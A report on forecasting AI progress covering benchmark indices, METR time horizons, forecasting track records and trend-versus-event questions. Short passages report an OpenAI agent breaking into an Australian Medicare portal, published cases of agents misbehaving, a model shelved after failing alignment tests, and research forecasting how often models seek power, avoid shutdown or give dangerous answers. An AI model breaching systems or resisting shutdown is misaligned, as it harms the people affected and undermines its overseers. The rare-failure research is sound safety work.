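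DRAM prices have therefore left their long decline, at least for now. The decline had depended on supply keeping up with demand, and supply fell short. A shortage lets manufacturers charge far more than their costs, so the higher prices do not mean that chips became harder to make. In November 2026 TrendForce expected price increases to shrink to between 0 and 5% a quarter by late 2027, with no fall before then, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). New factories may eventually bring prices down, but if they fell by 20% a year, undoing a 4.5-fold rise would take almost seven years.

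### Trends that lasted long enough to be famous

Moore's law is well known partly because it lasted for decades. Few people remember the trend in jet airspeed records, which rose from about 1,130 miles per hour in 1956 to about 2,070 in 1965, or roughly 100 a year. At that rate, the record would have passed 8,000 miles per hour by 2026. But the record in 2026 was still the roughly 2,200 miles per hour that an American SR-71 reached in 1976.

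Judging extrapolation by famous, long-lasting trends makes it look safer than it is. Suppose 1,000 trends each have a 5% chance of breaking every year. About 215 will survive for 30 years, and someone who studies only those will find no breaks in that period. Each survivor still has about a 40% chance of breaking in the next ten years.

A long record is more reassuring if some trends are less likely to break than others. Suppose half of the 1,000 trends have a 1% chance of breaking each year and the other half have a 9% chance. About 400 will survive for 30 years, and more than nine in ten of those will be trends with the 1% chance. The average survivor then has about a 13% chance of breaking within the next ten years, which is much lower than 40% but well above the zero one would infer from its record alone.

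## Which AI quantities have followed trends, and were they forecast well?

Several measures of AI progress have changed at a fairly steady rate for years, much as solar prices have. One is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, estimates that GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations in 2020 and Grok 4 about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025, so training compute grew a little over fourfold a year. Moore's law accounts for only a small part of this growth, because companies also bought many more chips. The trend therefore depends on how much a handful of companies are willing to spend. Developers now rarely publish these figures, but one outside guess for Mythos, a very large model from the AI company Anthropic, is around 10²⁷, roughly on the same trend.

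The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen even faster, but unevenly. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of matching a given test score was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. A forecaster who correctly predicted that prices would fall could still have been wrong about the next year's price by a factor of 100.

Small, cheap models kept catching up with earlier top models in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its family, scored 146 in March on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model of any size a year earlier, scored 145.

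### Combining many tests into one index

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems. Most benchmarks stop being useful within a few years because the best models solve nearly everything in them. To follow progress for longer, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that

score = 1 ÷ [1 + e^(−α(C − D))]

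where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α measures how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

The formula turns steady gains in capability into an S-curve of benchmark scores. If one gain raises a score from 1% to 10%, two more gains of the same size will raise it to 55% and then to 93%. Someone who watches only the benchmark sees slow progress, a leap and then a slowdown.

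Epoch AI's index uses this method and is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 162 in June 2026. Since September 2024, the best score among reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, has risen by 14 points a year. The best score among other models rose by 6 points a year.

Extending a straight line works well here if the line starts after reasoning models arrived. A line through the scores of o1-mini in September 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025 reaches 162.4 in June 2026, when the actual score was 162.5. But someone who started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and added 6 points a year would have predicted 142 for the same month, a miss as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Neither calculation is a strict hindcast, since Epoch AI revises old scores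 as new results come in.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures of AI progress. It fitted each curve to early data and checked its predictions for the following six months. On three measures, a pair of straight lines fit best, with the line for reasoning models two to three times as steep as the other. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the growth rate remains uncertain. The fourth measure, based on a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where models are easier to train because computers can check the answers, so progress in other areas may have sped up less.

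In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dates the acceleration in its index to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. Even in hindsight, it is easier to see that the trend changed than to say when or why.

### How long a task can AI complete?

The best-known series is the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is how long a task takes a human expert when the system has a 50% chance of completing it. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the system works for two hours.

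METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI system tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve of this form to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the time horizon and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and β is 1, the system has a 50% chance of success on a one-hour task, 20% on a four-hour task and 80% on a 15-minute task, so its 80% time horizon is 15 minutes.

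In METR's first paper on the measure, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes. They found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. METR later enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated doubling times for different periods. The last column below applies each one to Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025:

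| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon at the end of 2026 if growth continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 22 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 45 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | About 120 hours |

The estimated growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. With the old set, the doubling time since 2024 is 109 days, which means tenfold growth a year instead of seventeenfold.

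By 2026 METR was running out of hard enough tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest. In May it warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities, although the results were consistent with the trend.

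METR added much longer tasks in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. By then, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). The models did worse when the work required judgement. METR also asked the models to design new tests of AI, but its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

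Extending the seven-month doubling from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have predicted a horizon of about 7 hours by November 2026. The reported horizon was about 40 hours, roughly six times as long. The new tasks may explain some of the difference, but the trend since 2019 predicted the next 21 months poorly.

### What do the time horizons measure?

Equal steps on METR's scale may not be equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may explain some of the fast growth in 2024, when the best models were crossing that range, but it cannot explain the later rise from one hour to about 40 hours.

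The human times are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, finds that plausible errors in them change the doubling time by less than 10% but could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time were half its true value, every horizon would also be halved, but the growth rate would stay the same.

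METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares estimates based on METR's trend with figures from OpenAI and Google about their own staff's use of AI. The trend implies that in September 2026 the best models could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 177 times Google's, so the real horizons would be about 12 and 9 minutes.

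Some of that gap could come from requests that nobody could fulfil. With a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a β of 1, the 80% horizon is 10 hours, but it falls to 2.5 hours if 15% of the tasks are impossible. This fourfold drop would still explain only a small part of a hundredfold gap. METR warns that AI systems do worse on messy tasks, so a forecaster should not treat its horizons as a measure of how much office work AI can take over.

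### Has progress doubled its pace at Anthropic?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

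dprkay (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* to test another explanation. dprkay found that the data also fit a jump in capability when the large Mythos models arrived, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. This differs from the explanation METR had argued against, which was a single jump with no change in pace. At 1.63 times the old pace, two years would bring as much progress as 3.3 years did before, compared with four years if the pace has doubled.

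### Smooth averages and abrupt skills

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. The model's loss is its average prediction error over an enormous number of tokens, and it usually falls smoothly as training compute, C, increases:

loss = E + a·C^(−b)

E is the error that would remain no matter how large the model was, because nobody can fully predict what people will write. Developers can estimate E, a and b from small models and use them to forecast the loss of a much larger one. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute.

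Single skills can improve much less regularly, which makes a large model's performance hard to predict from that of smaller ones. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got less than 1% of the sums right. A version with 13 billion got 8%, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80%.

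Averaging explains part of the contrast. If a model acquires thousands of small abilities at different scales, its average error can fall smoothly even when each ability appears suddenly. Learning to add, for example, hardly affects the loss because very few tokens in ordinary text depend on addition. Similarly, the cost of a product with many components can fall smoothly even when the cost of each component drops suddenly.

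The way a test awards marks can also make a gradual improvement look sudden. Suppose a problem has ten steps, a model gets each one right with probability q, and only a correct final answer counts. The model then solves q¹⁰ of the problems. Its score rises from 0.1% to 11% as q rises from 50% to 80%, and reaches 60% when q reaches 95%. A forecaster who measured the individual steps would have seen the improvement much earlier.

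Later research suggests that performance on individual tasks is predictable only some of the time. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a simple trend in 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely.

Ho and colleagues had more success with an easier problem, estimating a model's score on one benchmark from its overall capability. For benchmarks with more than 40 known scores, their formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average. Some of the errors reflected specialisation. Claude models, for example, did better than expected on a coding test and worse on one that used images. The formula is least reliable for the hardest benchmarks, because when every model scores close to zero, nobody can tell how much more capability it would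 take to raise the scores. Forecasts can also be poor when scores are high, as happened with OSWorld-Verified in the CUSP test.

### The forecasting record

Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted what would happen by the end of the year in a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI. Epoch AI helped analyse the results. Most respondents had some experience in AI, and half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

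The Forecasting Research Institute collected an earlier set of forecasts in a 2022 tournament with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers when the institute reviewed them. One was whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which was also the subject of a bet in 2021.

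The most recent forecast is by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey and later joined METR. In January 2026 she predicted what the longest time horizon would be at the end of the year, and she revisited the forecast in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Quantity or outcome | Value at the time | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2%, then 24% with OpenAI's o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
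| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 55%, then 72% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |
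| AI gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | Not achieved | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Achieved in July 2025 |
| Longest time horizon at the end of 2026 | About 5 hours | 24 hours | About 40 hours by November |

The first seven rows are median forecasts from the AI Digest survey, and those for the benchmarks were fairly good. The FrontierMath forecast looks best, but some respondents already knew that o3 had raised the score to 24%. Benchmark scores also have a maximum, which limits how far a forecast can fall below the actual score. For Cybench, Epoch AI suggests that some respondents did not extend the past trend and that others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

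Revenue has no such maximum, and the actual figure was 1.9 times the forecast. About half of that error, measured in ratios, came from an out-of-date starting point. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used an August 2024 number for OpenAI, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose almost fivefold and the forecast implied a 3.4-fold rise.

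Forecasting the companies separately would have helped. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI had been growing by 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic by about 10 times. Multiplying OpenAI's $5.5 billion by 3.5 and Anthropic's $0.9 billion by 10 gives about $28 billion, close to the actual figure. When one part of a total grows much faster than the rest, the total's growth rate rises even if every part keeps to its own trend.

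The respondents expected faster AI progress than most people did, but they still underestimated revenue. They also overestimated public concern, so not all of their forecasts were too low.

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament did worse on AI. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred on the olympiad and three benchmarks, and experts gave 24.6%. These failures count for less than four independent ones would, because faster AI progress in general would raise all four results. The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

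On the resolved questions overall, individual forecasters did not beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The algorithm had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Even so, the result suggests that forecasters often gain little by using their own judgement to depart from a trend.

Cotra started from the growth trend since 2019, which implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours at the end of 2026. She raised this to 24 hours because progress might have sped up, and gave an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. By early March Cotra considered her forecast much too low, and her new guess was over 100 hours.

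The November figure of about 40 hours is at the upper end of her original range and well below her new guess. The year was not over, and METR had changed its tasks, so it is not yet clear which forecast was better. The case shows how hard it is to revise a forecast of fast growth after one imprecise measurement.

### Why a steady trend can still be hard to forecast

Misjudging a growth rate by the same proportion causes a larger forecast error when growth is fast. World population grows by about 1% a year, so a forecaster who expects half that rate will be wrong by only about 0.5% after a year. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year, so a forecaster who expects it to double half as often will be wrong by a factor of three.

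Forecast ranges become much wider over longer periods. Ho and colleagues estimated that capability on their scale was rising by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. When they extended this trend by three years and converted it to a time horizon, the range was 2.6 to 30 weeks.

AI progress also has fewer independent causes than a death rate or the price of a mass-produced good. A few companies build most of the leading models, and they soon adopt one another's methods. Reasoning models therefore raised many measures at once, so forecasters who had not expected these models could not cancel their error by averaging over benchmarks. To forecast the 2026 indices accurately in mid-2024, someone would have had to foresee both that a new training method would work and how quickly companies would adopt it.

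If METR is right about Anthropic, AI models are now speeding up the research that produces their successors, which could make growth accelerate further. A shortage of chips or useful research ideas could slow growth. Past data provide little evidence about either effect, because AI contributed much less to research during most of the years they cover.

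## How can an AI question be sorted as trend-like or event-like?

The answers to some questions about AI depend on the combined effect of thousands of separate improvements, while others depend on what one company or official decides. A forecaster who knows which kind a question is can tell whether to look for evidence in a series of past values or in the plans of a few people.

### Five tests

One test is how many separate contributions make up the answer and how similar they are in size. Suppose five companies account for 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5% of all spending on AI chips. By the formula Gabaix applied to large firms, the total is only as steady as if it came from three and a half equal companies. AI companies also adopt one another's methods and compete for the same chips, so the effective number of companies is even lower.

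It also matters whether one person or body can settle the question. If a chief executive, minister or judge could change the answer tomorrow, the forecast is about that person's decision, and someone who knows their plans may predict it better than someone with decades of data.

Past data are a good guide only if the process that produced them has stayed the same. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a collection of discovery statistics, reports that authors posted 377 new papers in combinatorics to the main preprint server in January 2026, close to the 2025 monthly average of 368. In July they posted 743. A forecaster who extended the 2025 average would have predicted about half that number.

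Some forecasts change their own chances of coming true. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a survey of methods published by the research organisation RAND, point out that optimistic forecasts about AI attract money and talent, which may speed up its development. Warnings can become less likely to come true, because a developer who expects a failure can prevent it.

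Finally, a question may ask for a level, a count or a date. The average score of ten companies' models next December is a level, and the number of those models that pass 90% is a count. The date when the first model passes 90% depends on whichever company is fastest, so errors about the other companies cannot cancel out an error about that one.

When the tests conflict, the most important one is usually whether a single decision could change the outcome, because one order can end a trend that has lasted for years.

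### When will a trend pass a given level?

For a threshold question, the waiting time is the number of doublings still needed multiplied by the time each one takes:

T = d × log₂(K/x)

Here x is the present level, K is the threshold and d is the doubling time. If a quantity has to double five times and each doubling takes four to seven months, it will reach the threshold in 20 to 35 months. If the present level is also uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, the number of doublings could be four to six, and the range widens to 16 to 42 months. The trend might break before the quantity reaches the threshold. If the chance of a break is 5% each year, the chance of one is 8% within 20 months and 14% within 35 months.

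Fast growth makes a quantity's future level harder to forecast, but it reduces some errors in forecasting when the quantity will reach a threshold. If the threshold turns out to be twice as high as expected, a quantity that doubles every four months reaches it four months later than forecast, while one that grows by 1% a year reaches it about 70 years later.

Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues considered the threshold question of when AI agents could carry out week-long projects. They wrote that this could happen by the late 2020s if time horizons kept doubling every seven months, or by late 2026 or early 2027 if the recent faster pace continued. By November 2026 the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, so the earlier date was right, at least for METR's tasks.

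### How often will a rare failure happen?

Developers may test a language model on a few thousand queries before release, but users can then send it billions a day. A failure that never appears in testing may therefore happen often in use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to estimate how likely such failures are.

A model's answers are partly random, so it may occasionally give a harmful answer to a query it nearly always refuses. For each test query, the researchers estimated the probability of a harmful answer, which is more informative than a single pass or fail. They then used extreme-value statistics, the study of unusually high or low values, to estimate the highest probabilities they would find in a larger set of queries.

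Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. The method assumes that, for large n,

−log Q(n) = c·n^(−k)

and estimates the constants c and k from the ten riskiest test queries. Suppose Q(100) is one in 100 million, or 10⁻⁸, and Q(1,000) is one in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, and the formula implies that it will halve again with each tenfold increase in n. Q(10,000) is then 10⁻², or 1%, and Q(100,000) is 10%. A test of 1,000 queries would probably produce no harmful answer at all, yet the pattern would reveal a serious risk at a larger scale.

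Jones and colleagues tried this on queries that asked Claude models for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the test scores, was too low 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence.

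The researchers also forecast how often a model would choose to seek power or avoid shutdown when given different instructions about its role. But these were multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently when it is free to do anything. None of the experiments went beyond about a thousand times the size of the test, and all assumed that later queries would resemble the test queries, which will not be true of attackers who study a model's weaknesses.

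As in a Poisson process, even if we can accurately forecast how often failures happen, we cannot predict when the next one will come or which user will see it. A developer who sees the forecast may also fix the weakness, which would lower the failure rate and make the forecast look wrong.

### Sorting real questions

The table applies the tests to some questions from 2026:

| Question | What settles it | Past series | Kind |
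|---|---|---|---|
| How many famous open mathematical problems will fall this year? | Many proofs, increasingly from a few companies' models | Long, but the process has changed | Trend-like, with a break |
| Will someone prove the Riemann hypothesis in November? | One proof | None | Event-like |
| How fast will AI capabilities improve? | Many improvements at a few companies | Several years | Trend-like |
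| Will OpenAI shelve GPT-6.1 Astra? | One company | Very few similar cases | Event-like |
| How many agent incidents will companies report? | Many incidents, and decisions to disclose them | Short | Count of rare events |
| Will an agent breach a particular portal? | One incident | None | Event-like |
| Will the US government force a company to withdraw a model? | One department | Almost none | Event-like |
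| Will Congress pass a given AI bill? | Two chambers and the president | Long, for bills in general | Event-like, with a base rate |

### Open problems and the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians used to solve famous problems at a low and fairly steady rate. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* fits a half-life of 117 years to conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, so each has about a 0.6% chance of being resolved in any year. At that rate, about three conjectures in a list of 100 would be resolved every five years. The data may be biased, but the rate was also low for about 100 problems collected by the mathematician Ben Green, of which 13 had dated solutions between 2019 and 2025.

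That rate stopped being a useful guide in 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the six months to early December. At the old rate, about 0.3 would have been expected. The previous record for a whole year was four.

There were signs of a change earlier in the year. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a February test in which AI models solved more than half of ten research-level questions within a week. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that in May an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. But in August, the collection of discovery statistics found only three AI-assisted solutions in 2026 on five well-known lists of problems, and called this weak evidence of acceleration.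 As Hendry warned about structural breaks, a few observations rarely show whether a process has changed permanently.

Extrapolating the new pace was risky too. The same page quotes the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, who expected in August that about 99% of current questions would have answers by the end of 2026. In early December, about two thirds of djbinder's 100 problems were still open.

One company can now change the yearly count in a day. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI released results on 372 problems on 6 October, after trying about 4,000. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved and had withdrawn three proofs by 10 October. If the company had waited until January, a forecast of the 2026 total could have been far too high despite being right about what AI could do.

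On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it as correct after checks with several independent programs. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check that also found no errors.

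Even someone who had known the new pace in advance could not have predicted when the proof would come. If 32 of 100 problems are solved in six months, a typical one has about a 6% chance of being solved in any given month, and the Riemann hypothesis was not a typical problem. On 22 September, Auffinger (2026) wrote in *Open problems, open mathematics* that no mathematician could predict where the field would be in two years, or even three months.

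The October release included a proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which one mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) had considered "complete science fiction". That result gave forecasters good reason to raise the chance of a full proof, but not to predict that it would come in November.

Forecasters had a better chance with a broader question. A 2025 survey cited by Sarma and colleagues asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by 2040. A quarter of them said 81% or more, and another quarter said 30% or less. If the chance were the same every year, 81% by 2040 would mean only about 10% a year, so even fairly optimistic experts may not have expected a solution so soon.

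### Releases, breaches, orders and laws

The pace of capability gains is trend-like because it combines many improvements in chips, algorithms and training. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, investment in hardware 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Multiplying these gives annual growth of about 11-fold, which the report rounds down to tenfold, in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra chips.

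A few boards of directors could change investment more quickly than any other factor. If investment stopped growing, effective compute would still rise 4.5-fold a year, but after five years it would be almost 100 times lower than on the original trend.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters reported the decision in September. Forecasters could not have predicted it from a trend in capabilities, because it depended on internal test results and on how strictly OpenAI applied its standards. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so foreseeing the decision mattered less for forecasting the best model available at the end of the year than for forecasting the October release.

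Counts of agent incidents are harder to interpret. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. If agents do more work, the number of incidents will probably rise unless the rate per task falls. But the number reported also depends on what companies notice and disclose, a difficulty Quetelet also faced with recorded crime.

In software security, reports can grow much faster than harm. According to the security firm VulnCheck, newly reported vulnerabilities rose 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number known to have been exploited rose 10%.

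A single breach depends on details that such counts leave out. According to Information Age, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. A forecaster could have expected an agent to break into an outside system that year, but to predict which one, they would have needed to know the agent's task, its access and the portal's weaknesses.

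Government orders can be equally hard to foresee. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare. One department made the decision, and there were hardly any earlier cases from which to estimate a base rate. It would have been easier to forecast whether governments would impose more restrictions of any kind on AI models over several years.

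Hundreds of legislators vote on a bill, but they vote in party blocs, and a president can veto the result. Only a few percent of the bills introduced in the US Congress become law, so a low probability is a sensible starting point for any one of them. Three major proposals to regulate advanced AI were before Congress in early December 2026, according to Transformer. If each had a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass could range from about 10%, if all three depended on the same political conditions, to about 30%, if they were alternatives and Congress would pass at most one.

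### When will AI reach human level?

Forecasters disagree about whether the arrival of human-level AI is a trend question or an event question, partly because they define it differently. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, cited by Sarma and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Neither definition includes a way to decide when it has been met.

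In 2020 Ajeya Cotra treated the arrival of AI that could transform the economy as a threshold question. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a model, and when somebody could afford that much, given trends in chip prices, algorithms and spending. She based the amount of computation on several biological reference points, ranging from what a human brain does between birth and adulthood (about 10²⁴ operations) to what all nervous systems did during evolution (about 10⁴¹). Her median date was around 2050.

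The smallest and largest of these reference points are 17 factors of ten apart. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, developers would reach the largest 17 years after the smallest. At the slower growth Cotra assumed, the gap was several decades. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040, and Sarma and colleagues report that later updates of such models give central estimates around 2030.

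Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, argued in a 2021 essay that the threshold had no sound basis. An AI system need not use computation the way brains or evolution did, so their totals do not show how much it needs. He compared the method to noting that a brain runs on about 20 watts and concluding that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. In his view, the amount of computation required falls as researchers' understanding improves.

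If Yudkowsky is right, the date depends partly on ideas that nobody has had yet, and Popper's argument against predicting discoveries applies. Holden Karnofsky, whose organisation commissioned Cotra's report, had already defended it as a way to bound the date, not pinpoint it. But even those bounds depend on which reference points are relevant. The trend in compute is much stronger evidence that AI will keep improving than that it will reach human level in a particular year.

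The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects progress to be continuous even if it is fast. He argues that AI will speed up AI research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, and that people will use the weaker systems, so the world will already have changed a great deal by the time much stronger ones arrive. In 2018 he made this view measurable by predicting that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even the gradual change he expects would be very fast.

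Yudkowsky thinks that one project could pull far ahead of everyone else before the economy had changed much. Such a jump has to happen at a particular stage of AI development, so the general frequency of jumps in technology is at best a loose guide to its probability. Even if Christiano is right, progress could be continuous inside a company and still surprise outsiders.

### The olympiad bet

In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a near-term prediction on which they disagreed, and chose whether an AI system would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at an Olympiad in that period.

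In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores, each with a model that solved five of the six problems but not the hardest. Yudkowsky's forecast of 16% was therefore closer than Christiano's 8%, though he too had thought gold less likely than not. Because his probability was twice Christiano's, the result doubles the odds in favour of whatever view led him to the higher number. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have moved only about 10% in Christiano's favour.

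The result is weak evidence for sudden jumps. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems finished one point short of gold, so anyone following the scores had a year's notice. Christiano underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics, but progress can be much faster than expected and still be continuous.

### What the 2026 surveys say about the methods

Sarma and colleagues rate trends in compute and investment as highly robust signals. They give a medium rating to the continuation of scaling laws, which relate compute and data to performance. They give a low rating to specific dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), their term for roughly human-level AI, and to forecasts of its economic impact. These ratings mostly fit the sorting tests, since compute has a long series of measurements and a date for AGI depends on an unsettled definition and threshold. The high rating for investment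 is less secure because a few companies decide most of the spending.

They also give a high rating to the shift in forecasts towards earlier dates. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, or roughly six years earlier per year. Expert surveys and compute-based models moved in the same direction. But a new AI model can shift all of these forecasts at once, and according to the survey, forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors.

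Nobody has been able to check whether AGI forecasts are well calibrated, because none has come due with an agreed result. In an earlier analysis of 95 AI predictions, cited by the survey, experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of the year in which they were asked. People who are well calibrated on questions that resolve within a year may not be able to predict when something unprecedented will happen.

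Genewein and colleagues likewise consider compute easier to forecast than capability. They also doubt that human-level AI will bring one transformative step, and think a series of changes across science and technology may be more likely. If so, a forecast of a single arrival date would leave out much of what governments and companies need to plan for.

Sarma and colleagues suggest choosing observable signs that would make planners revise their assumptions, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or doing more than half of AI research. Both are threshold questions. A series of time horizons already exists for the first, but the most informative data for the second are inside AI companies, and there is no standard way to measure AI's share of the research.
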